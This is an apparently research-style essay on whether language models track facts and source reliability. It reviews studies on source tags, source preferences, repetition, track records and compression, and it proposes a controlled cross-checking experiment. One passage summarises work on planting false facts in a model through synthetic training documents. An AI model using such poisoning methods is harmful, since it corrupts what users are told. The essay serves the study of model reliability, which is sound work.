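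Another result is hard to reconcile with careful weighing of evidence. In one variant, definitions under the reliable tag were correct for 95% of the aliases, and those under the unreliable tag for 5%. The network absorbed false definitions under the reliable tag more than correct ones under the unreliable tag, even though answers elsewhere in the training text contradicted the false ones. Suppose a definition under the unreliable tag identifies an alias as Cleopatra, and five answers elsewhere all fit her. The odds that the definition is correct start at 1 to 19. If only one wrong person in a thousand would fit all five answers, they multiply the odds by 1,000, to about 53 to 1. A network that modeled testimony would absorb this definition, and would not absorb one under the reliable tag that the answers contradicted.

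Another possible explanation is that Pythia relied on the tag because it could not check the definition against the five answers. That check requires recalling facts about the person and connecting six documents, which is hard for a model of this size, whereas the tag is in the definition itself.

That explanation does not account for what happened with the unfamiliar tag, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues had included in the second stage as a baseline. On the direct question about an alias's name, the network did better with definitions under this new tag than with those under the reliable one. A network that modeled testimony would give more weight to a source with a perfect record than to an unknown one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain the result, which disappeared when they mixed the two stages of training.

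They also tested whether the network stored which tag had defined each alias. In the standard word order, with the tag first, a linear probe on the network's state during a question could not recover which tag had defined the alias. They conclude that the network probably doesn't use information about the source when it answers. It seems to learn more from some definitions than from others during training, and then not to retain where they came from.

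A testimony model keeps each assertion connected to its source, so if the reliable tag turned out to be fraudulent, the model could revise its estimates for every definition that carried the tag. A network that has lost this connection could not do so, however accurately it had assessed the tag at the time. The loss is not inevitable, though, because the probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag in each definition.

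Pythia is an old and small model. The effect first became noticeable at a billion parameters and grew with size, but a newer experiment gives a reason to doubt that it is much stronger in larger models. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes how to plant false facts in a language model by training it on synthetic documents, and which features of the documents make this work. Documents that agreed with each other and stated the false fact directly had the strongest effect. Which people and institutions made the claims had little effect, although replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the planted fact on some tests.

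Both results can be right. Pythia's first stage of training rewarded attention to the tags, while nothing in the synthetic documents showed that one institution had a better record than another. A consensus model would respond most to agreement, as the newer model did. A testimony model might too, if it treated every document as an independent source. When ten independent sources that are each right 60% of the time agree on a claim, they raise its odds by a factor of about 58. The documents had a common origin, but a network that processes them one at a time has little chance of detecting it.

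### Documents that arrive without a source

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) point out in *The SMeL Test* that developers ordinarily train language models on undifferentiated documents, without source tags or other metadata. A network therefore has to distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. It also rarely encounters two documents on the same subject together, so to detect a contradiction it has to rely on what it has already learned, which also lacks clear attribution.

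Developers could keep the labels. Krasheninnikov and colleagues report that Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) put a fixed string in front of useful documents and found that the model then answered questions about those documents better. But "useful" depended on how often documents covered a subject, not on whether they agreed with anything else. A direct imitator would benefit from such a label, as it would from the web addresses described earlier, because both show which documents belong together.

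Ahdritz and Kleiman still expect models trained with such labels to learn skills that help in judging sources. This is plausible, because a network cannot estimate the reliability of a source it cannot identify. To show that models learn reliability as well as style from the labels, an experimenter would need to train on two labelled sources that write alike but differ in how often they are right.

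### Why current models favour some names

Since 2025, many researchers have put the source and the claim together in a prompt and measured which claim a finished chat model repeats. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, buildings and organisations from an existing data set. The two tables might, for example, list different dates of birth for the same person. They attributed the tables to invented sources, such as the civil registry of a fictional town or a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

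Government sources had the most influence, followed by newspapers, and then by private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Because the facts and the sources were fictional, the models could not have memorised who was right. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that with real names, a preference for certain sources can completely override the effect of the content, and that simple instructions often fail to remove this preference.

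All three models would produce these preferences, even though they look like trust based on reliability. An imitator with personas can treat an invented registry like other registries, although a literal table of who said what would have no entry for it. Writers who have both a registry entry and an anonymous post at hand usually repeat the registry entry, so a network that imitates them will do the same. A consensus model favours the registry because official records tend to agree with other documents, while a testimony model favours it because registries are usually right about dates of birth. These reasons coincide in most text, since writers tend to cite sources that other people accept, and people tend to accept sources that have been accurate.

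To tell the models apart, we need cases in which the reasons conflict. Popularity provides one, because a popular source is repeated often whether or not it is accurate. All 13 language models in Schuster and colleagues' tests favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that changes in language models' answers correlated slightly more with a source's popularity (0.07) than with external ratings of its reliability (0.03). Both correlations are close to zero, so this is at most a hint in favour of the consensus model.

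Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, looked inside the network for the origin of such preferences. They showed vision-language models, which read images as well as text, screenshots of news articles and changed only the masthead. They asked whether the outlet was a credible, trustworthy news source and measured the odds of "Yes" against "No". In their main model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the log odds ranged from 6.32 for the New York Times to −4.59 for the National Enquirer. The model's ranking of the eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. But the model rated the Daily Mail as credible, while the website gives it a low rating.

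When Liao and Cao also varied how well each article was sourced, the masthead had about 1.8 times as much influence as the content. They call this an override, saying that the model can recognise good sourcing but still gives more weight to the brand. But their question was about the outlet, and one badly sourced article tells us little about a newspaper with a long record, so a sensible judge would also give more weight to the name. The result would be evidence against a testimony model only if the question had been whether the article's claims were true.

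Liao and Cao reduced the masthead's advantage by 41% by adjusting a single direction in the network's internal state. The same adjustment also worked on seven outlets they had not used to find that direction. The network therefore seems to contain something like a reputation variable that applies to outlets in general and affects its answers. A testimony model needs such a variable to represent reliability, but the other two models can use one as well. A testimony model also needs a variable for what is true, which this experiment could not have detected.

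### Recognising a bad source and discounting it

Weighing testimony requires more than ranking sources correctly. Ahdritz and Kleiman generated documents about fictional subjects, such as a government agency, in the styles of different websites, and labelled each with a web address. They told the models to ignore untrustworthy documents. In the simplest task, only a document from an untrustworthy source, such as a fan fiction site, contained the requested figure, so the models should have abstained. GPT-4o and o3 repeated the unreliable figure at least 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but still repeated 71% of the figures from fan fiction.

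The same models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. When Encyclopaedia Britannica and fan fiction gave different figures, o3 failed to give Britannica's figure in 3% of cases, GPT-4o in 24% and Llama 3.3 in 33%. Every model could also identify the better source when asked separately.

A model can choose between two documents by ranking their sources, but a ranking isn't enough to decide whether to believe a single document. For that, the model needs an estimate of how often, for example, a fan fiction author gets an agency's budget right. A model that represents testimony this way would give the author's figure a low probability and abstain, while one that can only rank sources would have nothing to compare the figure with. Ahdritz and Kleiman favour another explanation, that models have trouble not copying whatever is in the prompt. Their third task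 supports this. When o3 had to write a summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, 41% to 87% of its summaries included material from the unreliable one, depending on the pair of sources.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* seems to suggest the opposite. When a prompt made models rate each source before answering, their changes of answer had a correlation of only 0.089 with an external measure of the source's reliability, but 0.46 with their own ratings. This suggests that the models used their ratings, but that the ratings were poor. Differences between the two studies could explain the conflicting results. Telling an encyclopedia from fan fiction is easier than ranking news sites, and a model that has just written down a rating is more likely to act on it.

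The models in the SMeL Test date from 2024 and 2025, so their failure rates may not hold for current models. But progress in general ability may not fix the problem. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* finds that bigger and newer models were better at responding to whether a claim was true, but not to whether its source was reliable.

### Repetition, stated accuracy and track records

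Repetition distinguishes the three models better than reputation does. A witness who repeats a statement adds no evidence, but a second, independent witness who agrees should count as new evidence whether the two statements are on one page or two. Schuster and colleagues tested this by setting one table from a government source against social media sources that agreed with each other or repeated themselves. They measured how much the language models' preference changed compared with one table on each side.

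| Social media side | Copies of the table | Separate users | Average change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 2 | 1 | 30 points |
| Two users' tables, shown separately | 2 | 2 | 34 points |
| One table that names both users | 1 | 2 | 6 points |

The change depended almost entirely on the number of copies. With two copies, all 13 models switched to the social media answer, even when both came from the same user. A testimony model would have ignored the repeated table and responded equally to two users in either layout, and so would a consensus model, which counts agreeing sources. The models behaved more like predictors that had learned that repeated text tends to recur. Instructing them to assess the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original preference.

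The result is limited because Schuster and colleagues measured the probability of an immediate answer, without letting the models reason first, and reasoning models did better on most of the SMeL Test. All 13 models also now have successors. Still, the result shows that a model can rank sources sensibly without treating their statements as evidence.

Experimenters can also state a source's accuracy in the prompt. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models wrong answers from sources described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma followed the wrong answer in 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of cases, while Qwen3-32B followed sources of low and high stated accuracy at similar rates. A model of testimony should respond more as the stated accuracy rises, as Gemma did. Qwen's results might still be consistent with modelling testimony if it was already confident in the right answers, but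 the paper notes that judging this would require knowing the models' confidence. Guo and colleagues provide stronger evidence against testimony modelling, because the models they tested moved towards answers from a source with a stated accuracy of 0%. Those models also moved further at a stated 1% than at 5%, so they were not using the number as a probability.

A statement of a source's accuracy is itself testimony. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) instead showed six models a track record. The prompt described two informants in a fictional village who had predicted a river's level for twenty weeks, and it listed every forecast next to the recorded outcome. One informant had been right 18 times and the other 10 times. Neither had a reputation outside the prompt, so a model could judge them only by their results.

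All six models gave a new river forecast more credence when it came from the better informant, by 16 to 41 points on a 100-point scale. By Bayes' rule, a reader who starts with no idea of the informants' accuracy should expect the better one to be right (18 + 1)/(20 + 2) = 86% of the time and the other one (10 + 1)/(20 + 2) = 50% of the time. If high and low water are equally likely beforehand, the reader's credence should differ by 36 points. The models' difference was 38 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 41 for Qwen3.5, about 30 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and less than 20 for GPT-5 and Llama 3.3.

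This is the most favourable result for the testimony model among the recent studies. A direct imitator that knew nothing about the informants would have treated them alike. The recorded water levels also serve as an anchor, although they reach the model as text. But people often write about track records, so a network that imitates careful readers would also prefer the better forecaster.

Guan then asked about subjects on which the informants had no record, such as a claim that a recurring fever came from conditions in the goat pens. Five of the six models again favoured the better informant, by 18 to 30 points. In GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the difference was slightly larger than for river forecasts. Being good at forecasting a river is poor evidence of being good at explaining a fever, so a testimony model with a separate reliability for each subject would have shown a smaller difference on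 the new subjects. These models seem to have treated accuracy as a general trait of the person, which is closer to modelling a persona than to modelling testimony.

The better record made almost no difference to the models, however, when the same informants blamed the fever on spirits. And if the better informant claimed to get his forecasts from a river spirit, his advantage on natural causes shrank by about 5 to 18 points, even with the same record. A reader who weighs evidence might discount him this way, because how someone gets one subject right affects how likely he is to get another right, but a reader who simply distrusts people who talk about spirits would do so too.

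Another of Guan's experiments suggests that models may respond to how well a statement suits its speaker. It attributed obscure, deliberately meaningless statements to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier study had found the scientist more credible. In ten of twelve comparisons, the models rated New Age statements higher when they came from the spiritual leader. When Guan reworded the statements in physics vocabulary, the leader's rating fell in all twelve comparisons, and the scientist's was higher in ten. The ratings followed how likely each speaker was to say the statement, which is what an imitator estimates, even though none of the statements could be true.

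## Does predicting text well require representing the facts?

Even if none of these experiments settles the matter, there is a general reason to expect language models to represent facts. When many assertions depend on one fact, a network that represents the fact can predict them all with less capacity than a network that learns each assertion separately. Training favours predictions that need less capacity, so it should push networks towards a variable that represents the fact.

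### The compression argument

People usually put this argument in terms of compression, because predicting a text well and storing it in little space are the same task. A program can use a model's predictions to encode a text so that a token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits. A token the model gave a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one it gave 1/8 takes 3 bits. The length of the encoded text is therefore the training penalty, measured in bits.

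In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat a language model as half of a two-part code. The first part describes the network, and the second encodes the text using the network's predictions. A regularity belongs in the first part if storing it there shortens the second part by more than it lengthens the first.

Facts seem to be regularities that help a model compress text. For twenty sources and a thousand towns, a direct imitator stores 20,000 probabilities, while a testimony model can store just 1,000 facts and 20 reliabilities. The testimony model still has to encode what each source said, but this takes fewer bits because it can use the facts and reliabilities to predict what the source probably said.

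Bengio and colleagues rely on a version of this argument for Scientist AI. They expect one factual variable to explain claims made in many contexts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues study a related incentive in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025): where true statements tend to occur together, a network can predict later tokens better by distinguishing true statements from false ones.

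Some indirect evidence also comes from a finding, cited in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), that models which compress text better also do better on other tasks. But reliable sources state the answers to most factual test questions, so a good imitator of those sources would score well too.

According to *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression*, pretraining keeps only the information relevant to the training objective. If so, a network should keep a fact only to the extent that it helps predict text. We can calculate how much a fact helps in simple cases.

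### What a fact saves

The figures below come from a new calculation, not a published study. It assumes that every question has a yes/no answer, that both answers are equally likely beforehand, and that sources make mistakes independently and are as likely to be wrong when the true answer is yes as when it is no.

Without any knowledge of the fact, an assertion is as unpredictable as a coin toss and costs 1 bit. If the predictor knows the fact, an assertion from a source with reliability *r* costs, on average:

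H(*r*) = −*r* log₂ *r* − (1 − *r*) log₂ (1 − *r*)

Knowing the fact saves 0.53 bits per assertion when the source is right 90% of the time (H = 0.47 bits), but only 0.03 bits when the source is right 60% of the time (H = 0.97 bits). Knowing the truth therefore barely helps to predict what a weak source will assert.

Suppose a code uses 1 bit to record the fact and then encodes the assertions given the fact. If the sources are right 90% of the time, this saves 0.53 bits per assertion, so the savings offset the initial bit after about 2 assertions (1/0.53 = 1.9). If the sources are right 60% of the time, that takes about 35 assertions (1/0.029 = 34.4).

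However, a predictor can average over the two possibilities, as the testimony model's formula does, without first choosing an answer. It can then shift weight from one to the other as assertions come in. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes a very general predictor of this kind that averages over every hypothesis a computer program can express, giving more weight to shorter programs. Its code is longer than the code based on the best hypothesis by at most a constant, the length of that hypothesis's program. For a single yes/no fact with even odds, the constant is 1 bit. Averaging therefore never adds more to the code's length than writing the fact down would, and it can add much less when the evidence is thin.

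The table gives the total number of bits that each method saves compared with treating every assertion as a coin toss.

| Number of sources | 90% reliable, fact written first | 90% reliable, averaging | 60% reliable, fact written first | 60% reliable, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.32 | −0.94 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.73 | −0.91 | 0.003 |
| 35 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 0.02 | 0.41 |

Averaging saves something from the second source onwards, so the thresholds of 2 and 35 sources apply to one coding scheme, not to every learner. A neural network could learn either method or something in between.

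But averaging does not remove the difference between strong and weak sources. Two sources that are right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions, so the first one's answer makes the second one's much easier to predict. Two sources that are right 60% of the time agree on 52%, barely more than chance. Knowing the first source's answer reduces the expected log loss on the second's about 280 times as much for the 90% sources as for the 60% sources.

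### Where the pressure is weak

If 35 independent sources are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 89% of the time. Combining them greatly helps someone who wants to know about the water, but it reduces the number of bits a predictor needs to encode their assertions by only 0.41 out of 35, or about 1%.

With three sources that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. A reader gains little from checking all three, since any one would have done nearly as well, but representing the fact they share cuts the predictor's loss by 24%. Training therefore strongly favours representing shared facts when the sources are reliable, even though imitating any one of them would already give the right answer 90% of the time, and favours it only weakly when cross-checking would help most.

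A defender of the compression argument could reply that small savings add up, because a network that has learned how to combine sources can do so for every question. If a million questions each had 35 weak sources, averaging would save about 400,000 bits, which is probably more than a general method would take to encode. I think this reply refutes the claim that the incentive is absent.

 The saving still has to compete with everything else that a network of limited size could learn.

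Pan and colleagues study this competition. In their account, a network learns grammar first, because grammar helps with every sentence, and then learns facts roughly in order of how often they appear. They tested this on artificial data in which some facts were much more common than others. Small networks learned only the most frequent facts. A network failed to learn facts below a certain frequency, which depended on the network's size, even if those facts appeared many times in the data.

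Pan and colleagues rank facts by frequency, but the calculation suggests that reliability also matters. Knowing a fact reduces a network's prediction loss about 18 times as much on an assertion from a 90% reliable source as on one from a 60% reliable source. A fact that only 60% reliable sources discuss would therefore need about 18 times as many mentions to be equally worth storing.

Facts also have consequences, which can add to the saving. Lead in a town's water affects what people write about lawsuits, new pipes and children's blood tests, and a network that represents the lead can predict all of this a little better. This is probably the best support for the compression argument when sources are weak. But some of these consequences follow from what people believe rather than from the facts. A school may switch to bottled water because its head teacher has read the rumour site, whether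 or not there is any lead.

### A popular belief can save more than the fact

The calculation so far assumes that the sources make mistakes independently. If they share a mistaken belief, that belief may be the variable that best compresses their assertions.

In the earlier example, a popular belief about the water is right in 70% of towns, and a source that repeats it 90% of the time is right in 66%. Knowing the belief saves a predictor 0.53 bits per assertion, about seven times the 0.08 bits it would save by knowing the fact. Because the source consults only the belief, a predictor that already knows the belief gains nothing by learning the fact.

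In this case, pressure to compress would lead a network to learn a consensus model. It would lead the network to add a separate variable for the facts only if the training text also contained enough anchors for that variable to improve compression overall.

### Training on right and wrong answers in equal numbers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, trained small networks on text that contradicts itself to see whether they would come to prefer the right answers. This is a single-author preprint from March 2026. Krestnikov has since revised it and withdrawn several of its original claims, so the results below are from the revised version.

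The main training text contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly, with no authors' names. One problem was to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In the first condition, the incorrect solution contained a random slip, giving an answer such as 2x + 11. In the second, the incorrect solutions to all problems of a given type followed the same wrong rule. The rule might be to multiply only the first term in the brackets, which gives 2x + 5.

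Krestnikov measured how a network divided its probability between the right answer and all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced. Right and wrong solutions were equally common in training, so a network that reproduced their frequencies, with no preference for the true answer, would give the right answer a probability of 50%. This probability is the *frequency-matching baseline*. If each problem had one right solution and four wrong ones, the baseline would be 20%.

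A network with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to the right answer against random errors, nine points above the baseline, but showed no preference for the right answer against a single consistent false rule. Results were almost the same with a second body of text, in which each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong solution. The right answer received 59.4% against random errors and 50.1% against a consistent rule.

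Next-token prediction does not reward the extra nine points. The training penalty is lowest when the network gives the right answer exactly 50%, because that is how often it occurs. A network that gave it 59% on every problem would have a penalty about 0.024 bits higher per answer. The preference presumably comes from how the network generalises, since right answers follow from the problem by rules that work every time and random errors do not.

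### Why one wrong answer is a poor comparison

A more common test compares the probabilities the network assigns to a right answer and a wrong one. The same 86-million-parameter networks gave the right answer the higher probability in 87.4% of pairs, which looks like a strong preference for truth.

Most of this accuracy comes from the way the wrong answers divide their probability. Suppose half the answers to a problem in the training text are right, the other half are split evenly among five errors, and the network cannot predict which error will appear. If it only matches these frequencies, it gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each error 10%. The right answer then beats each error in a pairwise comparison, although the five errors together are as probable as the right answer.

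When errors vary, the wrong answers split the probability between them, so a model's most probable answer can be more accurate than its training text. Low-temperature sampling favours the most probable tokens, so it needs a careful baseline. If the errors all follow one consistent false rule, there is only one wrong answer to compare with the right one, and the paired test between them has a baseline of 50%.

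The distinction led Krestnikov to withdraw the claim that had seemed to support the compression argument most strongly. The first version of the paper reported that the preference for truth grew as the false system became harder to compress. In the smallest networks, with 3.5 million parameters, accuracy on pairs rose from 46.6% with one false rule to 88.3% with ten. But when Krestnikov compared the right answer with all the wrong answers combined, its share of the probability fell from 47.9% to 38.7% over the same range. More rules had produced more wrong answers, so each had less probability even though their combined share grew.

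A separate experiment that varied how many constants a false rule had to store did not show the predicted increase either. Krestnikov now offers compression as one interpretation of the results rather than something the experiments measured. The revised version also drops the claim that the preference appears at every network size and the claim that consistent errors do worse than chance, a result that was a side effect of answer length.

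The experiment on stored constants also produced an exception to the main result. When the false rule had only one constant, the 86-million-parameter network gave the right answer 55.6% of the time, and smaller networks did so more often. A network can therefore give the true answer more often than the false one even when the false rule is consistent. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a rule determine the outcome.

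### Errors that a network can predict

A small network may score below the baseline because it can't do the mathematics, which complicates the measurement. On the main text, the smallest network gave the right answer only 18.6% of the time against random errors. Even when Krestnikov trained a network of that size on correct solutions alone, it gave the right answer just 64.1% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

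Krestnikov repeated the comparison on new problems, using networks of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The right answer received 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors, and close to 50% against a consistent rule. The pattern therefore also holds for larger networks and for problems they had not seen, although these networks are still far smaller than current commercial models.

In another condition, the wrong answer to a multiplication was the right product plus one of ten fixed amounts, and a digit in the problem determined which amount, so a network could learn the pattern. A network with 474 million parameters gave the right answer 43.4% of the time, compared with 54.9% when the errors were random. Krestnikov warns that the lower figure may mean only that the network gave the right answer a lower probability, though still a higher one than the wrong answer selected by the pattern.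 But the comparison suggests that how well a network can predict an error matters more than how much text is needed to describe it.

Unreliable sources often make errors that follow a pattern, like the rumour site's habit of posting "yes" about former factory towns. Training does not push a network to discard such errors.

How often an error occurs also matters. The smallest networks preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. These comparisons involve only one wrong answer per problem, so splitting among different wrong answers cannot explain the results. The networks preferred the majority answer, as a consensus model would.

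Mathematics is also a subject where a network is unusually likely to prefer the true answer, because it can work that answer out from the problem. A question about whether a town's water contains lead doesn't include the information needed to answer it. To prefer the true answer there, a network would have to combine what different sources say or use an anchor, and Krestnikov's networks had no named sources to combine.

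## Testing whether a model can cross-check unreliable sources

A reader who compares nine mediocre reports on a town's water can be right more often than any of the nine reporters. An experimenter could test whether a network can do the same by training it on named sources and setting the reliability of each one. But a network can also beat all its sources just by giving their most common answer, without having learned which sources are reliable.

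### The design

The experimenter has to invent both the facts and the sources, so that the network cannot know the answers or the sources' reputations beforehand. The experiment could then go as follows:

1. Make up 5,000 towns and toss a coin for each to decide whether its tap water contains too much lead.
2. Make up thirty sources with arbitrary names. Each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and errs equally often in both directions. Add one more source, the Register, which is always right.
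3. For 4,000 of the towns, write training documents in which the Register and nine randomly chosen sources each state whether there is lead.
4. For the other 1,000 towns, the test towns, write documents by nine random sources and leave the Register out.
5. Train the network on all the documents, and check that it gives each source's recorded answer under that source's name.
6. Ask about the test towns, first without naming a source and then under the Register's name. Record the probability of "yes" as well as the more probable answer.

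Each document should contain one source's statement about one town, and each statement should appear equally often. Otherwise the network might favour a source only because its statements appear more often.

Real facts would spoil the test because the model might already know them. In *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to settle conflicts between real websites about books, films and flights, and it outperformed established statistical methods. On the book data, it did much better when the prompt mentioned books and sellers than when it mentioned only entities and sources. The more specific wording gives no information about which sources are reliable, so the model may have drawn on what it already knew about authors and their names.

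The network can learn each source's reliability from how often the source agrees with the Register. Each source covers about 1,200 of the 4,000 training towns, enough to measure a 60% success rate with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with reliable and unreliable tags suggests that networks can learn such a pattern from separate documents. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains their result as an inference about each source's reliability, and cites other work in which language models inferred a hidden quantity from evidence scattered across their training data.

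Choosing the sources at random keeps the network from relying on memorised combinations. There are more than 14 million ways to choose nine sources from thirty, so nearly every test town has a group of sources that never occurred together in training.

If the network fails the check in step 5, it has nothing to cross-check, so a poor score on the test towns is little evidence about whether it can cross-check. A second version of the experiment would avoid this problem by putting the nine statements about a test town into the prompt, so that the network has to learn only the reliabilities in training. A network that passes the second version but fails the first can combine reports within a prompt, but not reports that it learned from separate documents.

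However, the prompt version has its own bias. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that nine models gave their prior leaning only 0.20 to 0.65 of its full weight when a prompt contained evidence. Part of what looks like cross-checking in a prompt could therefore be a general tendency to go along with whatever the prompt contains.

Asking without a source's name also has a drawback, because a text predictor answers the way unsigned text would continue, and this training text contains no unsigned documents. Including the Register's name specifies whose answer to predict. Because the Register is never wrong, the probability that it would say "yes" equals the probability that the water contains lead.

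### What an ideal observer would answer

For a test town, the ideal observer starts with even odds of lead. It multiplies them by 1.5 for each "yes" from a source that is right 60% of the time and divides them by 1.5 for each "no" from such a source. It then gives the more probable answer, which is the majority's answer when the sources are equally reliable.

With three independent sources that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), for a total of 64.8%. With five sources the majority is right 68.3% of the time, and with nine, 73.3%. A network that imitates a single source stays at 60% however many sources there are. With nine sources, the 13-point gap would be easy to detect on 1,000 test towns.

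The probabilities are more revealing than the accuracy. If the number of sources varies from town to town, the experimenter can compare splits like these:

| "Yes" and "no" assertions | Share of assertions that say "yes" | Ideal probability of lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 60% |
| 5 and 4 | 56% | 60% |
| 3 and 0 | 100% | 77% |
| 6 and 3 | 67% | 77% |
| 9 and 0 | 100% | 97% |

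The ideal observer uses only the difference between the two counts, so three unanimous sources provide as much evidence as a six-to-three split. A network that gives "yes" a probability of 100% in the first case and 67% in the second is reproducing the share of assertions, while one that gives 77% in both has learned how much evidence an assertion provides. "Yes" is the more probable answer in every row, so a score based only on right and wrong answers would not distinguish the two networks.

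### Voting without a fact variable

Suppose the network stores what each source said about a test town and, when the prompt names no source, gives each answer a probability equal to the share of sources that gave it. If six of nine sources say "yes", it gives "yes" a probability of 67%. This is the frequency-matching baseline again, and it involves no representation of lead or of any source's reliability.

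Developers rarely sample from such probabilities unchanged. They set a *temperature* T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the 67% stays 67%. At 0.5 it becomes 80%, and at 0.1 it becomes 99.9%. At low temperatures, the network almost always gives the answer that most of its sources gave. With nine sources that are each right 60% of the time, it is then right 73.3% of the time, as often as the ideal observer.

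Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can outperform every expert whose output it imitates. They assume that each expert is equally likely to answer any question and that the model fits the resulting mixture perfectly. At a temperature of 1, the model's score is the average of the experts' scores, so it cannot beat the best of them. At a low enough temperature, it can beat all of them if and only if always choosing its most probable answer would. They prove that this happens with a single expert who makes only random errors, and with several experts who each know a different subject and guess on the others.

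Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained networks of 50 million parameters each to predict the next character in records of games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one network, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not surpass the players in its training data.

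Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched the top move of Stockfish, a strong chess program, from 22.6% to 29.6%. The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions in which averaging over many players removes one player's blunder.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity. Voting helps only if people make different mistakes, so that no single mistake gets more votes than the right answer. In positions common enough to compare, the players rated up to 1500 varied their moves less than players in the two weaker groups. A similar limit applies to the towns, since nine sources that all make the same mistakes are no more useful than one.

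These networks may well have learned more than a blend of moves, since they had to play in positions that nobody had reached before. But the theory requires only a blend, so answers better than any source's are not by themselves evidence of a fact variable. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

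The problem remains when the experimenter asks under the Register's name, because a network that has no Register document about a test town might use everything it has stored about that town, which would blend the other sources. The experimenter can read the probabilities at a temperature of 1, as in the table, but adding cases in which the majority is usually wrong is safer.

### Three cases that a vote gets wrong

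**Unequal sources.** Suppose five sources cover each test town, one right 75% of the time and the other four 60%. An assertion from the stronger source has a likelihood ratio of 3, compared with 1.5 for each of the others, so it counts as much as about 2.7 of theirs. If the stronger source and one other say "yes" and the remaining three say "no", the odds of lead are 3 × 1.5 / 1.5³ = 1.33, a probability of 57%, whereas a majority vote would give "no".

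The experimenter can keep the vote at two against three but swap the stronger source with a weaker one on the other side. If two weak sources say "yes" and the stronger source joins the "no" side, the probability of lead drops to 25%. Because the vote count is the same, a network that changes its answer must be using what it learned about the sources.

Following the strongest source is not enough either. If all four weaker sources contradict it, the ideal observer sides with them and is right in 63% of those cases.

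Suppose only three sources cover a town, each is right 30% of the time, and all three answer "yes" when asked about lead. Starting from even odds, each "yes" multiplies the odds of lead by 3/7, which brings them to 27 to 343, a probability of about 7%. A majority vote would still give "yes". So would a network that imitates any of the three, because it can copy a source or ignore it, but nothing about imitation would lead it to reverse the source's answer.

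Any two of these sources agree on 58% of towns, the same rate as two sources that are each right 70% of the time. Because of this label-swapping problem, a network can learn that these sources are usually wrong only by comparing them with the Register, which they contradict on 70% of the training towns.

Small chat models do badly on a related test in which the prompt describes the source. In addition to prompts that stated a source's low accuracy, Guo and colleagues used prompts that attributed the suggested answer to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The log odds of the suggested answer should have fallen, but they rose in both models tested, by about 0.44 on average. A suggestion attributed to someone's dog raised them much more, by at least 2. However, training could give a network a thousand examples of the liar being wrong, instead of only a description in a prompt.

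Suppose five websites report lead in a town and two local laboratories report none. The websites all reprint one report by an author who is right 60% of the time. The laboratories work independently, and each is right 70% of the time. Starting from even odds, someone who counts the websites as five independent witnesses gets odds of 1.5⁵ / (7/3)² = 1.39, or a 58% probability of lead. Someone who counts the report once gets odds of 1.5 / (7/3)² = 0.28, or 22%.

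A model can detect the copying from its training data, because the five websites agree on every town, including the 40% they get wrong. Two independent sources that are each right 60% of the time would agree on only 52% of towns. The experimenter can compare the copies with five equally reliable websites that do their own research. Suppose all five websites say "yes" and the other two sources say "no". The ideal probability of "yes" is 58% if the five are independent and 22% if they are copies, but a majority vote gives "yes" in both cases.

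Copying is common in the text that models learn from. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-duplicate at another outlet. They consider this a lower bound, because their sample held only about 28% of the collection it came from, so many articles' duplicates were missing. Their method also misses reworded copies. When they had language models reword 200 articles, it detected none of the rewrites.

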